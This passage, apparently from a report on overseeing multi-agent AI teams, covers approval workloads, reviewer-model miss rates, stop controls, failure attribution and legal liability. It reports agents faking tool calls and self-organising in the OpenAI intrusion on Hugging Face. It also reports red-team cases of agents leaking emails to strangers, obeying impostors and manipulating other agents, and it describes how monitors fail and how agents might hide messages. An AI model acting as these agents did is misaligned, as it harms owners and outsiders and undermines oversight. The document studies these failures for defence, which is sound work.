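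People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, and it may be, but the figures don't show whether people stepped in at the right moments.

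Agents can share some of this work by asking when they are unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. With many agents, however, one person has to answer questions from all of them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) finds that each answer delays the other tasks waiting for that person. Adding another task can change which of two earlier questions the person should answer first, so an agent can't tell from its own task whether its question should come next.

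The study recommends that teams coordinate their questions centrally. If all eight subagents in the supplier job needed to know whether the rule covers spare parts, the orchestrator could ask the manager once. Agents should also keep working while they wait for an answer, and withdraw any question they resolve themselves.

### Approving plans and actions

If each of the 77 agents asked for permission once every ten minutes, the person overseeing them would get a request about every eight seconds, and few people would read that many requests carefully for long.

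Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked them to approve its actions. When the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. At one request every eight seconds, a supervisor would reach 50 requests in under seven minutes.

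The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer looking after a live system. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative. For both reasons, the 13.6% may be too low for careful professionals. The artificial conditions don't explain the decline over a session as easily, because they were the same for all the testers.

People look more closely at plans than at single actions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of plans. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangers they catch. Still, it suggests that a supervisor's time is better spent reviewing a few plans than hundreds of commands.

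The supervisor of a team of agents should read the assignments as well as the plan. A manager could approve a sensible plan to compare each supplier's deliveries with the rule without seeing that the orchestrator had shortened the date condition to "parts from 1 July onward". Reading eight assignments takes a few minutes, and one correction then fixes the problem for the whole team.

### Letting another model review the actions

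Anthropic's auto mode uses a second model to decide most approvals, and it blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at outside systems. In the experiment, it blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six that it had missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%. A tired human reviewer therefore adds very little as a second check.

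Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous, or the results of tool calls, which might contain planted instructions.

Subagents need extra checks. The orchestrator's assignment looks like a user request to the model reviewing the subagent, so anything in it seems authorised. Auto mode also checks each assignment before the subagent starts, while the assignment can still be compared with what the user asked for. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer goes through everything it did, in case a planted instruction took it over. If something looks wrong, the reviewer adds a warning but still passes the result to the orchestrator, which could ignore the warning.

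In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude went further than the user wanted, the reviewer missed 17%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. That mistake may be more likely in a team, where the user's wording passes through an orchestrator.

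Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that automated review is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that 11% of the dangerous actions still got through and asks for more independent confirmation. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which the reviewer missed 81% of risky actions across 128 ambiguous scenarios.

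A large team also gives the reviewer more chances to miss a dangerous action. If the reviewer has an independent 11% chance of missing each one, and the agents attempt ten, the chance that at least one gets through is about 69%. Anthropic doesn't report separate results for its checks on assignments and returning subagents, so the value of those checks is unknown.

### Harm that no single agent shows

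When one agent can read private files and another can email outsiders, together they can leak a file that neither could leak alone. A monitor that checks each agent separately would detect only two permitted actions.

Limits on individual agents have the same weakness. If an alert goes off when an agent deletes more than 100 records, ten agents can delete 60 each, or 600 in total, without triggering it. The monitor has to add up the team's actions and follow information from one agent to the next.

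The company running a team of agents is usually best placed to see how their actions combine. Anthropic says it can't reliably tell which API requests belong to the same job, so it studied the tool calls in them one by one. A model developer who sees only individual calls may never see what they add up to.

Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own identity, recording its actions, messages and intermediate results under that identity, and giving supervisors a map of how information moves between agents. They also recommend recording how each agent interpreted what it received. For supplier 23, the log would show that the subagent had read "from 1 July onward" as a date of manufacture.

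This record should also cover shared files. In 2025, an agent in the AI Village invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people kept telling them it did not exist. A note of who had created the file, and from what source, would have exposed the mistake. The case shows that correcting agents in conversation may not work while the false information is still in their files and memories.

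Logs help only if people can understand them. Today's agents mostly write to one another in ordinary language because their models learned from human text, but Reid and colleagues warn that training for efficiency could lead agents to write in forms that people can't read. Training could also teach agents to hide things if it rewards them for getting past a monitor, so Reid and colleagues advise against basing rewards on monitors' scores or the agents' messages. Even readable reasoning is incomplete evidence, since what a model writes doesn't always match how it reached its decision.

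They also suggest having software paraphrase messages between agents, which can remove many but not all hidden signals. Paraphrasing can also remove facts, as the supplier summaries did, so a team that does this should keep the original messages.

People can't read all these logs, so other models will do much of the monitoring. A monitor built on the same model as the agents may miss the same problems they do, because copies of a model make correlated errors. Using a different model only partly solves this. Reid and colleagues cite a study of over 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Simple rules, such as a limit on the team's total deletions, don't depend on a model's judgment.

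A company can measure how well its monitors and reviewers work by planting known errors in the team's output and counting how many they catch. The experiment with 1,053 testers planted one dangerous command for each tester. For a team of agents, some of the planted errors should be spread across two or more agents, because a monitor that checks each agent separately would miss them.

### Stopping the whole team

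Suppose the manager notices the misread date while the agents are still working and presses stop. In a poorly designed system, this stops only the orchestrator, and the eight subagents keep working unsupervised. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown signal pass from each agent to every agent it started. Subagents should also have a time limit, so that any the signal misses will stop eventually. The software should block new subagents before it sends the signal, because otherwise one could start just afterward and miss it.

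A person may be too slow to stop a team of agents in time. If 70 subagents each act once every ten seconds, they take 840 actions in the two minutes someone might need to read an alert and decide what to do. Automatic limits can pause the work sooner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes designs that first slow an agent's tool calls, then cut off its access to sensitive systems, and shut the agent down only in critical cases.

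The stop control should run in software that the agents can't change. One reason is that, in the off-switch game, agents that would wait for a person when alone may act without waiting when they are in a team.

Stopping can also leave actions half finished. For example, a subagent might be suspending orders from suppliers in breach and emailing each one to explain. If it stops between the two steps, a supplier has a suspended order and no explanation. The company can restore the order in its database, but it can't take back emails it has already sent. One solution is to group related actions so that the system can reverse them together. Irreversible actions need approval beforehand.

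There may be few enough irreversible actions for a person to review them properly. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, which would be eight in a job with 1,000 calls. The estimate relies on Claude's classification of the calls, and the share would be higher in a job that involves a lot of email. The system also has to recognise irreversible actions before they happen so that a person can review them.

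If all eight subagents share a login, the company can't cut off one agent's access without cutting off the others, and the log can't show which of them acted. Stopping an agent also doesn't cancel its login, and another agent may have a copy. Each agent should have its own credentials, limited to its task, and the company should cancel them when the agent stops.

Restarting can bring the problem back, as it did at OpenAI, where later agents used material that earlier ones had left behind. Before a restart, someone has to check the shared files and memories as well as the faulty agent. They should save the logs first, because wiping everything would destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

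### What the Singapore and Australian reports recommend

The Singapore report came out of a meeting of researchers, companies and government bodies in May 2026. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles, four of which deal directly with supervising a team. The table pairs those four with technical controls from the Australian report by Reid and colleagues.

| Singapore principle | What it requires | Related Australian controls |
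|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent stability | The system withstands failures that arise between agents | Test the whole team, including with deliberate faults at handoffs |
| Interruptibility | People can pause, redirect, stop and reverse agents, which can't tamper with the controls | Pass shutdowns down to subagents, limit their lifespan and number, allow rollback |
| Legibility | People can understand an agent's plans, tool choices and intermediate steps | Use readable handoffs, map the flow of information, provide tools for searching traces |
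| Human oversight | People make decisions at set points, depending on risk and reversibility | Sort requests by risk, limit each reviewer's workload, plant known errors |

The Australian limit on workload is the most direct answer to the attention problem. A company would decide how many requests a reviewer can handle, then track how quickly the reviewer approves requests and how many planted errors the reviewer catches. If the load gets too high, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Human attention then limits the size of the agent team, so the team loses some of the speed that made it attractive.

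Of these principles, Casper and Mindermann describe legibility as one of the best-established requirements in AI governance and multi-agent stability as one of the newest. But a requirement can be well established without anyone being able to meet it. For multi-agent stability, they mostly describe what companies have built. Anthropic's service for managed agents, for example, limits how many agents can run at once and how far they can delegate.

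Few of the controls have published measurements. Automated review of risky actions has the most, nearly all from the company that sells it. The dashboard experiment tested a way to make agents' work easier to follow but found no significant gain in people's sense of control. Reid and colleagues give no measured results for their oversight and shutdown controls, and neither report gives a figure for how reliably a stop command reaches every subagent.

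The companion report also covers only agents that malfunction or that someone misuses or compromises, not agents that work as designed but pursue the wrong goals. It leaves some questions for future research, including how to retire agents safely, which includes ending their subagents and background tasks, cancelling their credentials and preserving the evidence.

A company can test its own stop button before that research is done. It can run a typical job in a copy of its systems, press stop at random moments, and count the agents still running, the logins that still work and the actions left half finished.

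## Who is answerable for what a team of agents does

Suppose the manufacturer trusts the report that wrongly cleared supplier 23. It accepts the August delivery and sells products containing the banned solvent, and a customer has to recall them. Asking who is answerable raises three separate questions: which agent's step caused the mistake, which person or company had authority over that agent, and who has to pay for the recall.

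The answers may differ. The orchestrator's loose wording started the error, the purchasing manager ordered the work, and the manufacturer sold the products. Good logs could identify the faulty step without settling who owes the customer money. A court could order the manufacturer to pay without learning which agent went wrong.

### Finding the step that went wrong

In automated failure attribution, a program reads the trace of a failed job and names the agent and the step at fault. MAST sorts failures into types, while attribution looks for the fault in one particular run. The usual target is the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success:

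t* = min { t : correcting step t makes the job succeed }

Everything before step t stays as it was, and the later steps adjust to the correction.

Two steps in the supplier 23 case fit this definition, since either a clearer assignment or a correct reading of it would have saved the report. The formula selects the assignment because it came first. That suits an engineer who wants to repair the system, but it is a weak basis for blame, because the other seven subagents read the same phrase correctly.

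*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines two measures that researchers use to score these failure-attribution programs. Step accuracy is how often a program picks the exact step at fault. Agent accuracy is how often it picks the right agent, even if it blames that agent for the wrong action.

The first widely used test was Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed traces, each with the decisive error marked. The 126 short traces average about nine steps, and the 58 long ones about 52. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that early methods found the step with the decisive error about 15% of the time in traces of ten steps and almost never in traces of nearly 100.

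Their own method first has a model list suspicious steps and map which steps depended on which. It then imagines corrected versions of the steps around its main suspect and estimates how close the final answer would come to the right one. If S_i is that closeness after correcting the first i steps, the credit for step i is

ΔS_i = S_i − S_(i−1)

In one trace, a browsing agent returned incomplete definitions from a programming language, the orchestrator passed them on without checking them, and a third agent made up a solution from them. Correcting either of the first two steps would have improved the answer but not fully fixed it, so the method attributed the failure to the made-up solution.

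Averaged over six models, the method found the right step in 44.8% of the short traces and 20.7% of the long ones. It also requires the correct answer, which is available for a failed exam question, but the manufacturer had no list of true offenders.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) presents a newer method that does not require the correct answer. It checks selected handoffs to see whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully, which helps distinguish an agent that introduced an error from one that only passed it on. In the paper's example, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. An agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents repeated the mistake. Tracing the wrong answer back to its source would lead to the program, even though the program's output was correct.

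Across five test sets with 1,228 failed runs, the method found the right agent 66.8% of the time and the right step 57.6% of the time. On Who&When's long traces, step accuracy was only 31.0%. That is well above the roughly 2% expected from a random guess among 52 steps, but the method still picks the wrong step in more than two out of three cases.

Tests in which researchers planted the error also raise the average. On the largest such set, step accuracy reached 80.9%. When the method flagged a decision in that set as a misuse of its source, that decision was the decisive error 59.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% in Who&When, where the failures arose naturally. An investigator of a real failure should expect results closer to the lower figures.

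Some failures are not the fault of a single agent. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some traces in a newer version of the benchmark have several acceptable answers, and *ASCon* (2026) redefines the task so that a program can name several faulty agents and steps. Reid and colleagues go further and describe "diffuse causation", where harm comes from many individually reasonable actions. If agents each stay under their own limits but together delete too many records, better investigation won't identify one of them as the agent at fault.

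Wang and colleagues warn against using their method to judge accountability automatically, and at these accuracy rates they are right. The method is wrong most of the time on long traces, so it should not decide which company pays, though it can still help a person choose where to start reading.

### What it took to investigate OpenAI's agents

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much work attribution takes at full scale. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used about $400,000 worth of model time, or roughly $300 a transcript, which OpenAI provided free.

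The three investigators could not read so much text, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, often with large trees of subagents. These analyst agents produced well over a thousand pages of reports. The investigators checked what they could but had to trust much of the rest, and they say the analyst agents were often unreliable. Some errors went unnoticed for quite a while. The analyst agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying, which may have made that agent's behaviour look more innocent than it was.

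Some of the attacking agents had run on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model the investigators used for their analysis. The investigators saw no sign that their AI analysts lied to them but could not rule it out. Using a different model for the analysis would have removed at least that worry.

The investigators also had to check whether the records were complete, so they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. But most transcripts were missing a small part, and none gave times for individual actions. At least 96 transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. The fakes they found were small, obvious experiments. More careful fakes would have been harder to find, and attribution depends on logs that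 the agents can't alter.

The investigation traced influence through several layers. For example, in a random sample of 30 agents, the work of nine led back to one coordinator, though with a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half. While active, the coordinator itself sent only about a tenth of all assignments on the message board, so much of its influence probably came through agents that delegated further.

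No person had appointed that coordinator. OpenAI had instructed every agent to use only the intended flaw in its target program, but agents may have treated assignments from one another as instructions. So the investigators could show who had influenced whom, but the assignments had not come from anyone entitled to give them.

OpenAI set the period, agreed the questions with the investigators, and could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators took no payment. They had planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they revised their report substantially as a result. If they had stopped after the first visit, their account would have been much less complete.

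### How authority passes down the chain

The person or company an agent acts for is its principal. When an agent delegates work, it should pass on only the permissions that the work needs:

subagent's permissions ⊆ orchestrator's permissions ⊆ manager's permissions

The purchasing manager may be able to suspend orders, email suppliers and read their files. The orchestrator needs only to email suppliers and read their files. The subagent for suppliers 21 to 25 needs only to read those five suppliers' documents until the job ends. A useful record of its actions would identify that subagent, the orchestrator that started it, the manager who ordered the work and the limits on the subagent's access.

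The chain can fail even if every agent has the right permissions. In one such failure, which security engineers call the confused deputy, an agent that lacks a permission asks another agent that has it, and the second agent carries out the request as if someone had approved it. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to this, because their training seldom teaches them to question whether a requester has authority. They recommend checking authority again at every sensitive action instead of accepting another agent's message as proof.

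In one example, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. Several days of negotiation follow, during which a manager realises the limit should have been $10,000 and changes it in the company's system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Every record in the company's system is correct, but the seller now has a deal and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

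The record can also fail to link an agent's action to a person. This can happen when logins are shared, when the log omits which of several employees gave the agent its task, or when the company never linked the agent to a responsible owner. Reid and colleagues point out that existing identity standards can close all three gaps inside a single organisation, so a company that can't name the person behind an agent's action has usually not applied them.

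Two of the ten Singapore principles deal with accountability. The first, traceable identity, requires each agent to have a unique identifier that others can verify, and credentials that are limited in scope and time and that it can't transfer. The agent should act openly on a user's behalf instead of posing as the user. The second, auditability, requires that authorised people can reconstruct what the agents decided and did from logs that reveal tampering. In a team, whoever runs the orchestration software is responsible for keeping the separate logs consistent.

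These principles are harder to apply to subagents that exist for a few minutes, since a company can't register each one by hand. The software has to issue an identity when it starts a subagent and cancel it when the subagent finishes. Even an agent with a registered owner can still follow instructions from somebody else.

### Whose orders an agent follows

In February 2026, 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own machines. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes the results. Each agent had an owner, but other people and agents could also write to it. Four of the six ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

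The agents did most of what strangers asked, as long as it did not look harmful. One researcher with no authority over an agent told it he was short of time and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent sent him 124 records, and later the full text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him.

Another researcher changed their display name to match the owner's. In the existing chat, the agent noticed the different account number and refused to obey. In a new private chat, it had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted the name. It then deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the impostor administrative access.

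In the most instructive case, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and save a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which the agent was supposed to do particular things. The agent refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded each refused instruction until the agent complied. The agent tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down and removed people from the server. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

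A log of that agent's actions would show it following its own saved rules. To find the person behind those rules, an investigator would need the document's editing history, which was on an outside website. Records therefore have to cover both who gave an agent its task and who can change the files it treats as instructions.

These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers also ignored the software's security advice against giving strangers direct access to an agent. Some attacks failed, and one agent warned another about a researcher's suspicious requests.

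In another case, an agent disabled its own email program without its owner's knowledge to protect a stranger's secret. Shapira and colleagues ask, but don't answer, whether the fault lies with the stranger, the agent, the owner who set no access limits, the developers who gave it unrestricted control of the machine, or the company that trained the model. Their list shows that identifying the agent that acted does little to settle who is answerable.

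### When the agents have different owners

A single company can fix most of these gaps in its own team, but it has less control in the other two governance tiers that Reid and colleagues describe.

| Tier | Finding the cause | Finding the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | It can join up all the logs | It can link every agent to a named owner |
| Federated: several organisations accept common rules | Each holds part of the record, and the rules have to require them to share it | A shared system has to verify whom each agent acts for |
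| Open: no common authority | A company may have only its own side of the exchange | The other agent may have no verifiable identity |

A company can leave the top tier without noticing. The supplier team did so when supplier 22's customer-service agent answered the team's email. If that agent sent a false certificate, the manufacturer's logs would record its arrival but not how the agent produced it or whether anyone at supplier 22 had approved it.

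Organisations in the federated tier can sign their own records so that any later alteration can be detected. A signature commits the organisation to its account, though it doesn't prove that the recorded action took place. If two accounts conflict, the signed records show exactly what each organisation claimed.

In the open tier, an agent can cause harm and return under a new name. Moltbook, a social network for agents, had over 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or nearly 90 agents per person. Reid and colleagues compare the missing identity system to Let's Encrypt, the free service that issues security certificates to websites. Nobody yet provides a widely trusted equivalent for agents. Even if someone did, cancelling an agent's identity would be hard without a central service that everyone checks.

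### Who has to pay

Organisations had this difficulty long before AI. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the "problem of many hands" because so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible. He proposed judging each official by what they contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion, rather than putting all the blame on the person at the top or spreading it over the whole group.

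Those tests work poorly for a team of agents. An agent may contribute most to the harm, but it has no money and can't fear dismissal. The people who set it up may have contributed little to the harm and barely foreseen it. Civil law can get around this by making someone pay without deciding who deserves the most blame.

The EU's AI Act mainly sets out who must prevent harm and keep records. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, must build in automatic logging and human oversight. Companies that deploy these systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the systems, and keep the logs for at least six months. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or sells it under its own name, takes on the provider's duties. Providers also need written agreements with their component suppliers on sharing information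 and technical access.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A team that checks suppliers' paperwork would probably not count as high-risk anyway. The Act also does not give victims a general right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make AI liability claims easier but withdrew it in 2025.

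The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date.

Several of its rules deal directly with harm involving many parties. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely, although the company can rebut this. If two companies are liable for the same injury, the victim can claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide the cost. A patient harmed by a team of medical agents might therefore not need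 to find the decisive error.

The directive, though, lets only individuals claim compensation, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use exclusively for work. The manufacturer could not use it to recover the cost of its recall, nor could Hugging Face use it to recover the cost of an intrusion.

US law relies more on older, general rules. Under agency law, an employer is liable for what its employees do within the scope of their work. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, so an AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. The effect is often similar, since the user can't shift the blame onto the tool. Under the electronic transactions law that nearly every state has adopted, software can also form a binding contract that no person reviewed, so the buyer in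 the $20,000 example could well have to honour the deal.

Negligence is the usual claim for harm outside a contract. The claimant has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A court might ask whether the company tested the whole team of agents, limited its permissions and responded to alerts. Purely financial losses are often hard to recover this way, even when the company was careless.

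US courts have also dealt with uncertain causes. In *Summers v. Tice*, a California case from 1948, two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not prove whose shot had hit him. The court held both liable unless one could show that the shot was not his. A similar rule might help someone who cannot prove which of two companies' agents harmed them, but only if both companies had been careless.

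### Whether existing law is enough

One view is that existing law suffices because some person or company always chose to run the agents. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute that it caused the harm.

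This view is convincing when one company runs the whole team. The customer bought the products from the manufacturer, and it matters little to the customer whether a person or a subagent misread the date. Tracing the fault matters more if the manufacturer later tries to recover the money from the company that sold it the agents, though the contract between them may settle that claim before anyone examines a trace.

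The other view is that naming a deployer doesn't guarantee that anyone has to pay. Shapira and colleagues argue that under current designs, responsibility can be neither clearly attributed nor enforced. The claim is too broad for a company's internal team, but it fits the open tier well, where a victim may be unable to identify the other agent's owner, or the owner may be an individual with no money. If several companies each took reasonable care but their agents caused harm together, a negligence claim could fail against all of them.

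The attack on Hugging Face falls between these views. The deployer is known, but a claimant alleging negligence would still have to show what reasonable care required during such a test, and that OpenAI's response to the early alerts fell short of it. Criminal law is harder to apply, because the main US anti-hacking statute requires intentional access, and none of the people involved seems to have intended the attack.

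The independent investigation does not resolve these points. Legal responsibility was not among its seven questions, and its agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the intrusion went, both of which a court would want to know.

Companies can settle part of this before anything goes wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend assigning accountability in advance to system owners and the people who approve actions, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding one decisive step. The manufacturer could make the purchasing manager answerable for the report and give that manager time to check it. Its contract with the seller of the agents could set out who keeps the logs, who may read them after a failure, and how the two companies share the cost if the logs leave responsibility unclear.
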